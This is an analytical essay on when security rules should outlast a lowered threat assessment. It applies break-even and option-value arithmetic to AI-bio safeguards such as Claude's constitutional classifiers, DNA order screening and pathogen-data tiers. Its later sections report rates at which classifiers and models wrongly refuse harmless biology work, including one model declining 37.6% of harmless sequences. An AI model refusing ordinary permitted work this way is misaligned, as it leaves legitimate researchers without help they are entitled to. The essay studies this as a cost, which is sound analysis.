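# When keeping security rules after a threat assessment falls is rational

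## What it means for a rule to outlast its threat assessment

Governments and companies base security rules on threat assessments, which are judgements of how likely a kind of attack is and how much harm it would do. A rule can stay in force after the assessment behind it changes. In May 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, because it could not rule out that they were needed to stop the model from helping novices with biological weapons. Nine months later, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reported a trial in which novices who could use Claude Opus 4 and other leading models completed a set of laboratory tasks modelled on making a virus no more often than novices who had only the internet (5.2% against 6.6%).

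Anthropic said from the start that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the company's danger threshold. The trial therefore raises the question of when it is reasonable to keep a security rule after the danger looks smaller, and when the rule remains only because nobody has removed it. The question is older than AI: travellers face it at airport checkpoints, and critics of American counterterrorism spending ask it about most of what the government has added since 2001.

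### What "the assessment fell" can mean

A threat assessment can fall in different ways. The best estimate, which is the analyst's single figure for the chance of an attack or for the harm, may drop. That figure may instead hardly move while the uncertainty around it narrows, so that the range no longer includes the most frightening possibilities. Or an investigator may show that one route to an attack does not work while other routes stay open. The novice trial did a little of each, so it is hard to say how much it should count.

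The central estimate of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet, clearly came down after the trial. AI systems had begun to outscore specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as a researcher who worked on the trial recalled in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) therefore expected 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence of tasks, against 12% of the internet group. In the trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI group finished it, as did 5 of 76 in the internet group. A statistical model that pooled results from all the tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on the core sequence was about 1.3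 times the internet group's, compared with 2.25 times in the forecasts.

The uncertainty narrowed much less. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The pooled model's 95% range for the core sequence was 0.69 to 2.35, and the forecasters' 2.25 is just inside it. This evidence could reassure someone who had feared a tenfold effect on novices, but not someone who had feared a doubling.

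The trial tested only beginners working alone with chat models from mid-2025, in a laboratory the researchers supplied, and left out the step of obtaining materials. It gave no information about trained biologists using the same models, about later models, or about specialised biology software, and Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as an estimate of the worst case. SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If wrong advice is why beginners fail, a better model could remove the obstacle, whereas a lack of hands-on skill may hold them back for years.

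Anthropic's threshold and its safeguards cover different groups of people. The threshold concerns what a model could do for people with a basic scientific education, as Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, so a trial on novices bears on it directly. The safeguards apply to every user, so they could keep much of their value even if a study completely ruled out the risk from novices.

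### The keep-or-drop rule

To decide whether a lower assessment should end a rule, one needs some way of setting the remaining danger against the cost. The usual method comes from risk analysis, and Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, set it out for terrorism. The benefit of a security measure is the product of three quantities: the probability of a successful attack without the measure, the loss if the attack succeeds, and the share of that risk which the measure takes away. Keep the rule if

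r × p × L > c

where p is the yearly chance of an attack without the rule, L is the loss from an attack, r is the share of the risk that the rule removes, and c is what the rule costs each year. All four are hard to know, and p is usually the worst. Mueller and Stewart therefore recommend turning the sum round and asking how high p would have to be for the rule to pay for itself. That figure is the break-even probability, and it equals c ÷ (r × L).

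In an example with invented numbers, an attack would cost $500 billion, and a rule that costs $50 million a year removes 10% of the risk. Ten per cent of $500 billion is $50 billion, and $50 million is 0.1% of that, so the rule breaks even if the probability of an attack is 0.1% a year, or one attack in a thousand years.

| Yearly chance of attack without the rule | Expected benefit per year | Cost per year | Decision |
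|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $50 million | Keep |
| 0.2% | $100 million | $50 million | Keep |
| 0.05% | $25 million | $50 million | Drop |

Whether a rule is still worth keeping depends on whether the new threat estimate is above or below the break-even probability, not on how far the estimate has fallen. If the break-even probability is 0.1% and analysts lower their estimate from 1% to 0.2%, they have cut it by four fifths, but the rule is still worth twice its cost. If they then lower it to 0.05%, a smaller cut in both absolute and relative terms, the rule no longer pays for itself. The answer can also change while the threat stays the same. If attackers learn to get around the rule, so that it removes 2% of the risk instead of 10%, the break-even probability rises to 0.5%, and a rule that was worth keeping at 0.2% now costs more than it saves.

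Mueller and Stewart used the method to criticize American spending. By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the attacks of September 2001. They generously assumed that the extra money removed 45% of the risk, and found that it would break even only if there would otherwise be 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, like the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010. Their figures imply a loss of about $100 million per attack. The loss in the invented example is 5,000 times larger, which is why a chance as small as 0.1% can justify the rule. They concede that extreme cases, such as regularly preventing a nuclear attack on a city, could justify the spending, but argue that anyone worried about such cases should fund measures aimed at nuclear material. Rules about AI and biological weapons are similarly narrow, so this argument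 does not count against them.

Break-even analysis has a weakness where the losses are largest. Nobody can measure the difference between a yearly chance of 0.2% and one of 0.05% for a kind of attack with no track record. The analysis helps when all plausible values of p are on the same side of the break-even point. Otherwise, it mostly helps people see what they disagree about.

Officials also have to choose which value of p to use. Mueller and Stewart argue that officials spending public money should be neutral toward risk and use average estimates, not the worst case. The average can differ from the most likely value. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that the yearly chance is 0.05% and thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 2%. Her average is about 0.25%, well above the line in the running example, even though the value she thinks most likely is below it. A study that ruled out the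 2% possibility would change the decision from keeping the rule to dropping it, even though her most likely value would stay the same.

Not everyone accepts strict neutrality. Mueller and Stewart themselves cite work for the Department of Homeland Security by Lisa Robinson and colleagues, who valued a saved life at about $7 million and suggested perhaps twice that for risks that people dread and cannot control. Doubling L in the running example for that reason halves the break-even probability to 0.05%, so the rule marked to be dropped in the table would exactly break even.

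### Why a rule survives, and whether it should

There are four common explanations for why a rule stays after the threat assessment has fallen, and three of them are claims about the quantities in the inequality.

Keeping a rule after its threat assessment falls can be rational because the lower estimate of p may be mistaken. Keeping the rule then has option value, the benefit of holding a choice open until better information arrives. The rule may also have become cheap to keep, since much of its expense may have come at the beginning and c is now the cost of one more year. If that has fallen to $10 million in the running example, the break-even probability is 0.02% and the rule is worth keeping even at the lowest estimate in the table. Finally, the rule may be deterring attackers. Analysts normally observe the threat with the rule in force, while p is the threat without it. If a rule removes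 90% of the risk and analysts now put the yearly chance of attack at 0.05%, the chance without the rule is 0.5%, so they would be wrong to treat the low number as a reason to repeal it.

The remaining explanation is inertia, where nobody decides to review the rule, or capture, where an industry has deliberately shaped it to serve its own interest. This explanation concerns the people in charge of the rule and leaves open whether the rule is worth its cost.

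People often confuse the motives behind a rule with its merits, in both directions. For example, some suppliers of synthetic DNA screen orders by checking what a customer wants to have made. Large American synthesis companies have endorsed a law that would require every supplier in the country to screen, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit. The companies have a commercial reason to support it, since firms that screen have had to compete with firms that save money by not screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, counts industry support among the sources of the policy's momentum and regulatory capture among its risks. But even if the companies wanted the law purely to raise their rivals' costs, it would stop the same dangerous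 orders, and r × p × L might still exceed c by a wide margin.

A rule can also be well meant and worthless. American airports used to ask passengers whether they had packed their own luggage and kept it with them. Nobody seems to have profited from the question. Mueller and Stewart list its removal among relaxations that they judge mostly sensible and that travellers accepted without fuss.

Motive does matter as evidence, because somebody has to supply the estimates. An industry that profits from a rule will tend to overestimate p and underestimate c, so outsiders should discount its figures. With voluntary safeguards, the bias could run either way. Anthropic judges its own compliance with its policy, as Perrigo noted. It has a reputation for caution to protect, but it also has paying customers who dislike having harmless questions blocked. Either way, the remedy is to get the estimates from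 someone else. Motive also affects what "rational" means. An official who keeps a useless rule to avoid blame for the next attack may be acting rationally for himself, but the inequality compares the public's costs and benefits, and by that standard he is making a mistake.

### The AI-bio restrictions

AI-bio restrictions are rules, public or self-imposed, that limit AI models, data or services to prevent their use in making biological weapons. The most familiar are refusals and classifiers. Developers train a model to decline dangerous requests, and run separate programs that scan requests and answers and block a narrow class of material. Vetted access limits who may use a tool. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers openly release only the tools with very little potential for misuse and check the legitimacy of users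 for the rest. Security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is meant to stop thieves from running the model without its protections. Anthropic described more than 100 such controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Limits on pathogen data apply before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers, of which the lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restriction. Screening of DNA orders applies when a design becomes physical material. Under a White House policy issued on 5 November 2026, recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that verify the customer and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of a DNA sequence.

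Companies adopted many of these measures voluntarily, but some obligations come from public law. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess and mitigate biological risks.

The restrictions overlap, which changes the calculation for each one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) defends layers of imperfect safeguards partly as a hedge against inaccurate measurement of the risk. On that reasoning, a single reassuring study is not enough to justify removing a layer, since the layers are there partly because studies can be wrong. But each layer also reduces the risk left for the others to remove. If screening of DNA orders already stops most attempts, a classifier removes less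 of the original risk than it would alone, so its r is lower. An analyst who assesses every layer as if it were the only one will therefore overvalue them all.

For AI and biology, the question of a rule outlasting its threat assessment is mostly one to ask in advance, because official and company assessments had risen by late 2026 despite the novice trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported that the United Kingdom had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. On RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (October 2026), the host called AI's design of entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people, a powerful warning sign. Rules written while assessments are rising will sooner or later face a lower one, or at least a claim of one. The White House policy on DNA orders calls for a review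 at least every four years, so the first is due by November 2030.

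## Keeping a rule because the lower estimate may be wrong

A review that lowers a threat assessment replaces one uncertain estimate with another. Officials who suspect that the new estimate is too low can adjust it to reflect that suspicion, then check whether the rule's expected benefits still outweigh its burdens. Or they can accept that the burdens are greater for now, but keep the rule for a limited time because better information is coming and the rule would be expensive to bring back. Both approaches are forms of hedging, but they rest on different assumptions and can fail in different ways.

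### The average and the likeliest value

The rule in the running example costs $50 million a year and breaks even when the yearly chance of an attack without it is 0.1%. A small doubt can hold the average estimate above that line even after a steep fall in the likeliest value. Suppose analysts now put the chance at 0.01% but allow a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the threat and that the true figure is 2%. Their average is

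0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.209%

which is about twice the break-even probability, so the rule prevents about twice what it costs.

Almost all of that average comes from the 10% chance that the analysts have misunderstood the threat. If new evidence halved the most likely value to 0.005%, the average would barely move, but if it cut the chance of a misunderstanding from 10% to 4%, the average would fall to about 0.09% and the rule would no longer be worth keeping. Someone who wants to repeal the rule therefore has to show that the analysts are unlikely to have misunderstood the threat.

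It is reasonable in this field to allow a 10% chance that the lower estimate is wrong. The experts who forecast the novice trial overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold, and the next error could be an underestimate.

### Rare disasters and thin evidence

The loss from an attack is also uncertain, and the same arithmetic applies. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 would cost $500 billion and one in 100 would spread so far that it cost $50 trillion. The average loss is then about $1 trillion, and the break-even probability falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%. Including one attack in 10,000 that is a hundred times worse again would add another $500 billion to the average. Each further case that is a hundred times rarer and a hundred times worse would add the same amount, so the average loss and the break-even probability depend on where the analyst stops.

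A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes falls off slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that analysts of rare catastrophes should expect fat tails. People learn from experience about the middle of a distribution, where most events happen, but they learn little about the extremes because there are too few cases to count. An analyst who estimates from limited data how widely outcomes vary must allow for error in that estimate, which fattens the tail of the forecast.

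Weitzman's main result, which he called the dismal theorem, is that under his assumptions the expected value of guarding against the worst outcomes grows without limit unless the analyst puts a bound on how bad the end of civilisation would be, much as regulators put a value on a saved life. The result then depends heavily on the bound. In one illustration, Weitzman set the bound at 1,000 and the chance of a life-ending catastrophe at about 0.5%, and found that people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid the catastrophe.

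Taken at face value, that principle would justify nearly any security rule aimed at a catastrophe, but Weitzman did not take it that way. He asked whether it would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", said he did not know, and wanted analysts to judge case by case how much they really know about the tail. He was firmer about the opposite mistake of treating a small, imprecise probability as zero.

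Weitzman listed biotechnology and pandemics among the half a dozen or so nightmare scenarios that might compare with climate change, but he thought genetically modified crops much less worrying, since evolution has already tried endless combinations of genes and kept only the fittest. That argument applies to accidents, and gives little reassurance about an attacker who wants to cause harm and does not care whether the organism would thrive in the wild. Weitzman also thought that climate disasters leave more room for correction than biotechnology does because they develop slowly. If an attack is the first sign that a threat assessment was too low, the assessment will be corrected too late to prevent the loss.

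The possibility of an extreme loss strengthens the case for a particular rule only if the rule reduces that risk as well as the ordinary one. A filter that stops beginners may do nothing against the skilled and well-funded group that could cause the worst outcome. If so, the $50 trillion case should be left out of that rule's benefits, and the relevant loss is again $500 billion. Rules can also create extreme risks of their own. Weitzman asked how to weigh the worst outcomes of warming against the worst outcomes of remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering. Similarly, a restriction on biological data that slowed vaccine research would make some future natural pandemic worse, and an analyst who counts remote possibilities in favour of the restriction has to count that one against it.

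Weitzman described his theorem as a generalised form of the precautionary principle, the idea in several treaties that governments should not use unsettled science as a reason to delay preventive measures. Gollier and Treich (2020), in *Precautionary principle*, identify three economic effects that may support the principle. The first is ambiguity aversion, people's dislike of risks whose probabilities they do not know. The second is the precautionary effect, the tendency of careful people to make sacrifices now when they expect to face more risk later. The third is the irreversibility effect, which gives people a reason to avoid steps they cannot undo while they are still learning. The case for keeping a rule that currently loses money is based on this third effect.

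### Option value

Dropping a rule at once can be a mistake even if officials' average probability estimate, with all their doubts included, is below the break-even probability. The argument comes from land use, where Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can reduce its net benefits, so an efficient policy would generally restrict the activity to some degree.

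The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, works through a simplified version. The owner of a forest can clear it for farming now or wait one period. The income from farming is known, but the forest may turn out to be very valuable, for example because of genetic information in its species, or fairly ordinary. In the OECD's numbers, an owner who waits will preserve the forest if it proves valuable, for a total of 320 against 140 from clearing it then, and clear it if it proves ordinary, for 140 against 60 from preserving it. An owner who clears the forest today gives up the chance of the 320, while one who commits today to preserving it for ever risks ending up with the 60.

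The usual cost-benefit calculation misses this, because it compares the average value of clearing with the average value of preserving, as though the owner had to choose once and for all. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the difference as a formula. In the terms of a security rule it is

option value = E[max(keep, drop)] − max(E[keep], E[drop])

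where E means the average over everything that officials might learn. The first part is what they can expect if they learn the facts and then choose. The second is what they can expect if they choose now on the basis of averages. The first part is never smaller than the second, since someone who has seen the facts can always ignore them.

Fisher's formula holds even for a decision maker who is neutral toward risk, as Mueller and Stewart want officials to be, so the argument for delay doesn't depend on a cautious temperament. Fisher stresses that being able to postpone a decision has value only because the decision maker will know more later. The OECD likewise says that people gain nothing by delay if they cannot resolve their ignorance.

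The OECD describes option value as the gain from following a better plan. An agency can find that gain only by comparing a plan that uses the new information with one that does not. The OECD therefore warns against defending a rule by counting option value as a separate benefit on top of the others.

### A year's wait, with numbers

Suppose the average estimate is now 0.08%. The rule prevents $40 million of expected loss a year and costs $50 million, so it loses $10 million a year. A study will report in one year. There is a 20% chance that it will put the yearly chance of attack at 0.3% and an 80% chance that it will put it at 0.025%. (These average out to 0.08%, as they must if today's estimate already reflects what the analysts expect to find.)

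The decision made after the study will hold for ten years. If the figure is 0.3%, the rule prevents $150 million of loss a year at a cost of $50 million, a gain of $100 million a year, or $1 billion over ten years. If it is 0.025%, the rule prevents only $12.5 million a year and officials will drop it. Bringing back a dropped rule costs $300 million.

| | Keep for one year, then decide | Drop now, reinstate if necessary |
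|---|---|---|
| First year | −$10 million | $0 |
| If the study finds 0.3% (20% chance) | $1,000 million | $1,000 million − $300 million = $700 million |
| If the study finds 0.025% (80% chance) | $0 | $0 |
| Expected total | $190 million | $140 million |

Keeping the rule for a year is better by $50 million. The two plans differ in only two respects. Officials who keep the rule pay one year's shortfall for certain, and officials who drop it pay the reinstatement cost if the news is bad. So they should wait if

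q × K > s

where q is the chance of bad news, K is the reinstatement cost and s is one year's shortfall. Here q × K is 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, against a shortfall of $10 million.

The condition can easily fail. If reinstatement costs $40 million, q × K is $8 million, less than the $10 million shortfall, and officials should drop the rule now (dropping it is worth $192 million and keeping it $190 million). If no study is coming, keeping the rule loses $10 million a year with no offsetting benefit. Waiting for a study also wastes $10 million if no result could change the decision. For example, if the only possible results were 0.07% and 0.09%, both below the break-even probability, officials would drop the rule either way.

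Raising the reinstatement cost above $1 billion makes no further difference, because officials would already not bring the rule back even after bad news. Dropping it would then be final, like clearing the forest, and would be worth nothing, while keeping it for a year would still be worth $190 million. Fisher's formula puts the option value at $200 million, because officials who learn first can expect $200 million from the ten years, while officials who must choose on averages would drop the rule and get zero. The $10 million difference between the two figures is the cost of waiting. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates two measures that people often confuse, the value of learning once one has decided to preserve something and the net value of preserving it. In this example they are $200 million and $190 million, and officials should base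 their decision on the smaller one.

The cost of reinstating a rule includes losses from delay as well as direct spending. If bringing the rule back takes a year and the yearly chance of attack is 0.3%, the public loses that year's net gain of $100 million, which would make up a third of the $300 million reinstatement cost in the example.

AI-bio restrictions differ greatly in how hard they are to reinstate. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch a filter back on, so the harm from wrongly removing it is mostly the exposure while it was off. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has downloaded them, or a pathogen dataset once others have copied it. A legal duty to screen DNA orders falls in between, since suppliers would have to rebuild their systems and the government would have to pass the rule again. The hedging argument is therefore strong for restrictions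 that prevent a release and weaker for those that are easy to restore.

### Different thresholds for starting and stopping

Arrow and Fisher's landowner can never undo development. Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) studies a firm that can reverse its decisions at a cost. The firm must decide when to enter and leave a market while the price of its product fluctuates unpredictably. Entering costs money, and leaving may too.

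Under a simple calculation, the firm would enter the market when the price covers its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, and leave when the price falls below its running costs minus interest on the cost of exit. Dixit found that the firm should instead wait for a higher price before entering and a lower price before leaving. Between those two prices, a firm that is in the market stays in and a firm that is out stays out, which economists call hysteresis. Dixit found this effect to be significant even when the unrecoverable costs were small.

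The gap between the prices at which a firm enters and leaves a market widens as unrecoverable costs rise. A higher entry cost makes a firm put up with losses longer, because it would have to pay that cost again if it left and prices recovered. It also makes a firm wait longer to enter, because it would lose the cost if prices then fell. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the result to a broad class of assumptions about how prices move, under which the gap still tends to widen as these costs grow.

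The running example has the same structure. Officials who keep an existing rule for a year should compare the shortfall with the chance of bad news times the reinstatement cost. Officials considering introducing a new rule a year before the study reports should compare the first year's net gain with the chance of good news times the set-up cost, because after good news they would have spent that money for nothing. Suppose setting up the rule costs as much as reinstating it, the study has the same two possible results as before, and only the chance of each result varies. The thresholds for today's average estimate are then as follows.

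| Cost of setting up or reinstating the rule | Keep an existing rule if the estimate is above | Introduce a new rule if the estimate is above |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| $40 million | 0.083% | 0.145% |
| $300 million | 0.049% | 0.237% |

If a rule is expensive to reinstate and a study is coming, the common test of whether anyone would introduce it today is the wrong way to decide whether to keep it. If reinstatement would cost $300 million and the estimate is 0.08%, officials should keep the rule if it is already in place, but should not otherwise introduce it. At 0.04%, they should drop it despite the cost of reinstatement.

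The last column also shows that expecting better information does not always favour more precaution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied this for pollutants and other substances whose harm builds up with use. They compared two economies that face the same risk, one in which scientists will learn more about the damage and one in which they will not. People who expect to learn have a reason to do less now, because they can put off sacrifices and adjust later. But those adjustments will sometimes leave them carrying more risk, so they also have a reason to do more now to prepare.

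Gollier and colleagues found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", meaning how strongly they save against future risk, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For one common way of modelling preferences, that requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, so the condition fails at the value of 2 that Weitzman used in his 83% illustration. Gollier and colleagues modelled how much of a substance to consume, so their result does not overturn the waiting condition for a rule that is either in force or not. But it weakens the use of coming research as a general argument for precaution.

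### Whether the hedge ever ends

A sceptic can reply that an official who reasons like this never has to drop a rule, because some doubt always remains and someone can always propose another study. Gollier and Treich warn that groups may try to exploit a lack of scientific evidence for their own ends, and that people can misuse the precautionary principle for demagogy or protectionism. Stewart, in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty*, rejects strong versions of the principle because uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, though he thinks regulators should count both the public's aversion to large harms and the value of further information.

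Defenders of hedging can answer that the waiting condition already limits how long the rule should be kept. In the example, waiting costs $10 million a year and saves an expected $60 million in reinstatement costs once, so it is worth waiting up to six years for the study. If nobody knows when the study will report, waiting is worthwhile as long as there is at least a one in six chance each year that it will. If no one has commissioned a study, that chance is zero and the argument does not support keeping the rule.

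Reassuring results also weaken the case for keeping the rule as a hedge, even when the studies are poor. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but has only a 36% chance of detecting the bad case, which was the novice trial's chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The chance of bad news is then 20% × 36%, or 7.2%. Multiplied by $300 million, that is $21.6 million, which is more than the $10 million yearly shortfall, so the study is still worth a year's wait. If it finds nothing, the chance of the bad case falls from 20% to about 14%, the average estimate falls from 0.08% to about 0.063%, and the yearly shortfall grows to about $18.5 million. A second study of the same quality would have only about a 5% chance of bringing bad news, so waiting for it would save an expected $15 million. That is less than the shortfall, so officials should drop the rule.

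The argument for waiting eventually runs out, but the argument from averages may justify keeping a rule indefinitely. A 10% chance that analysts have misunderstood the threat will stay at 10% for as long as nobody investigates it, so a rule that rests on it will pass the test every year. If the 10% is a sober judgement, there is no reason to end a rule that prevents twice what it costs. But the number is easy to invent, because supporters of a rule can always describe a worse scenario and give it a small probability.

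Weitzman's point that zero is also an invented number is a reason not to ignore the scenario, but it does not establish the right number. It is fair to ask the rule's defenders what evidence would lower the 10% to about 4.5%, the point at which the rule's expected benefit no longer exceeds its cost. If they cannot name any, they are proposing permanent insurance at $50 million a year and should defend it as permanent, rather than as a temporary measure until the facts are in.

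### What a year of keeping the rule destroys

Keeping a rule can do permanent damage, although the waiting argument is based on the assumption that only dropping a rule is hard to undo. A laboratory that cannot get pathogen data may never run its project, and a student may choose another field. A treatment may arrive a year late, after some of the patients who needed it have died.

The economists who developed these ideas knew that both taking a precaution and forgoing it can have irreversible effects. On global warming, the OECD weighs prevention spending that cannot be recovered against warming that cannot be reversed, and Weitzman makes the same comparison. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs one way, and that the idea remains poorly defined. If so, both sides of any dispute about a rule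 can claim to be avoiding an irreversible step.

The remedy is to include the lost research in the shortfall, along with the rule's other costs. In the example, waiting is better by $50 million, so if keeping the rule for a year also destroys research worth more than $50 million, officials should drop the rule now. The value of the research is hard to estimate, but leaving it out amounts to estimating it at zero.

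Defenders of a narrow rule can reasonably answer that much research is only delayed and that some restrictions hardly affect it. The tiers that Bloomfield and colleagues propose for biological data would leave the vast majority of it unrestricted. This answer is weaker for a filter that also blocks harmless questions from thousands of biologists. A pandemic would be a far worse irreversible loss than a delayed project, as defenders sometimes add, but the calculation already includes that loss in the harm from an attack, so they should not count it twice.

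### When the rule blocks its own test

The worked example assumes that the study goes ahead whether or not the rule stays, but keeping the rule often prevents the study. If every developer blocks dangerous biology questions for every user, outside researchers cannot measure how much the models would help without the blocks. If a rule closes off a dataset, few people can find out whether the data would help an attacker. Officials may then keep the rule because evidence is missing, even though the rule is the reason it is missing.

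If researchers can carry out the study only after the rule is dropped, the decision in the running figures reverses, and the prospect of better information becomes an argument for repeal. Officials who keep the rule lose $10 million a year and learn nothing. By dropping it, they could learn the answer and reinstate the rule if the news is bad, an option worth $140 million.

Defenders of the rule may reply that officials can usually keep it and exempt the study. A developer can give vetted researchers a version of the model without the filter, and a data archive can let an approved team test how much its restricted files help. The rule still applies to everyone else during the study, so the value of keeping it returns to $190 million, minus the exemption's expense and added risk. In this example, officials should grant the exemption if its expense and added risk total no more than $50 million.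 If they refuse one well below that limit, they can no longer defend the rule by saying they are waiting to learn more.

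## Keeping a rule because it now costs little

A security rule can be worth keeping even when nobody expects to learn more about the threat, because governments and companies often pay much of its cost at the start, and ending the rule does not recover that money.

A sunk cost is money that no later decision can recover. For a rule already in force, the relevant figure is the marginal compliance cost, which is the cost of one more year of the rule, excluding money already spent to set it up. So far, the running example has included only $50 million a year. Suppose that setting up the rule also cost $800 million for software, secure facilities and training, all of which last ten years. Spread evenly over those years, without interest, the set-up cost adds $80 million a year, bringing the full cost to $130 million a year.

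| Yearly chance of attack without the rule | Expected benefit per year | Adopt the rule today? ($130 million a year) | Keep it if already set up? ($50 million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2% | $100 million | No | Yes |
| 0.05% | $25 million | No | No |

A new rule breaks even when the chance of an attack is 0.26%, and an existing one breaks even at 0.1%. If analysts put the chance at 1% when officials adopted the rule, it was well worth adopting. At 0.2%, adopting the rule from scratch would lose $30 million a year, but keeping it once it is in place gains $50 million a year. This gap between starting and stopping doesn't depend on uncertainty, unlike the one that comes from waiting for better information.

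The $800 million already spent is not itself a reason to keep the rule. An official who says the government has spent too much to stop now would also keep the rule at 0.05%, where it loses $25 million a year. Opponents also make the mistake of counting past spending if they quote the $130 million to argue for repeal, since repeal saves only $50 million.

The set-up cost is also not entirely sunk. The cost of continuing includes whatever officials could gain by selling the equipment or giving the staff other work. When the equipment wears out after ten years, officials have to decide again whether to spend the $800 million, and at 0.2% they should let the rule lapse. AI safeguards need replacing sooner than buildings do. Anthropic built its 2025 classifiers, the programs that scan requests and answers, from one small model and later versions from that model's successor. In 2026 it spent several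 weeks rewriting the rules for another classifier and retraining it. Developers therefore pay some of the set-up cost again with each generation of models.

The argument is most vulnerable to costs that appear in no budget. Suppose the rule also delays research worth $60 million a year. One more year then costs $110 million and prevents $100 million of loss, so officials should drop the rule at 0.2% after all. The answer changes once the hidden cost passes $50 million a year. In a country that spends $50 billion a year on life-science research, $50 million is a thousandth of that spending, equivalent to about two hours of each researcher's working year.

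### The computing bill

Anthropic has published more about the cost of its classifiers than most developers or agencies have about other AI-bio restrictions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers estimated the 23.7% from the average length of 1,000 random exchanges on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and the prices Anthropic charges customers for processing text. They assumed an efficient set-up. The figure leaves out engineers' time and testing, which for an earlier prototype involved 405 people and an estimated 3,000 hours or more. It also comes from a classifier for chemical weapons, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a classifier for biological weapons.

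*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that greatly reduces the compute needed for checking. A very light check, which reuses calculations the model has already made, covers every exchange, and only the suspicious ones go on to a classifier that uses more compute. The paper reports a fortyfold reduction, but relative to an intermediate design that used about 50% more compute than the 2025 classifiers. Together these figures imply an overhead of about 0.9%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, which takes a lot of compute to run, and the same checking would be a larger share of the total for a model that takes less.

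If computing were the only cost, the break-even probability for these filters would have fallen more than twentyfold in a year. A company that thought the threat had halved in that time would have had a stronger reason to keep its filter at the end of the year than at the start.

### How often filters block harmless work

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues measured wrongful refusals by running the classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The share of refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. With the earlier prototype's rules, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much, so the rate of wrongful refusals depends heavily on how broadly the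 developer defines what is forbidden.

The 2026 figure of 0.05% comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran the classifiers in the background on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. They call it a flag rate, the share of exchanges the classifiers marked, whereas Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries.

Both figures are averages over everyone who uses the service, including people who want help with an email or a spreadsheet. Suppose one exchange in 200 concerned professional biology and all the flags fell on those. An overall rate of 0.05% would then mean a rate of 10% for biologists. Anthropic has not published a separate rate for them alongside these figures.

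Tests on biological material give much higher rates. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen, some toxins and others harmless, and recorded how often each model declined. On harmless sequences, Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 6.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 declined 37.6%. Sonnet 5 also declined more of the toxins than Opus 4.8 did, 82.8% against 76.4%, but the margins of error overlap. Its extra caution therefore meant about 31 more refusals for every 100 harmless sequences and perhaps six more for every 100 toxins. Screening sequences is one specialised task, so the 37.6% rate is no better than the 0.05% rate as a guide to a biologist's ordinary work. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) complain that there is no shared evidence base for comparing how models treat legitimate research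 requests.

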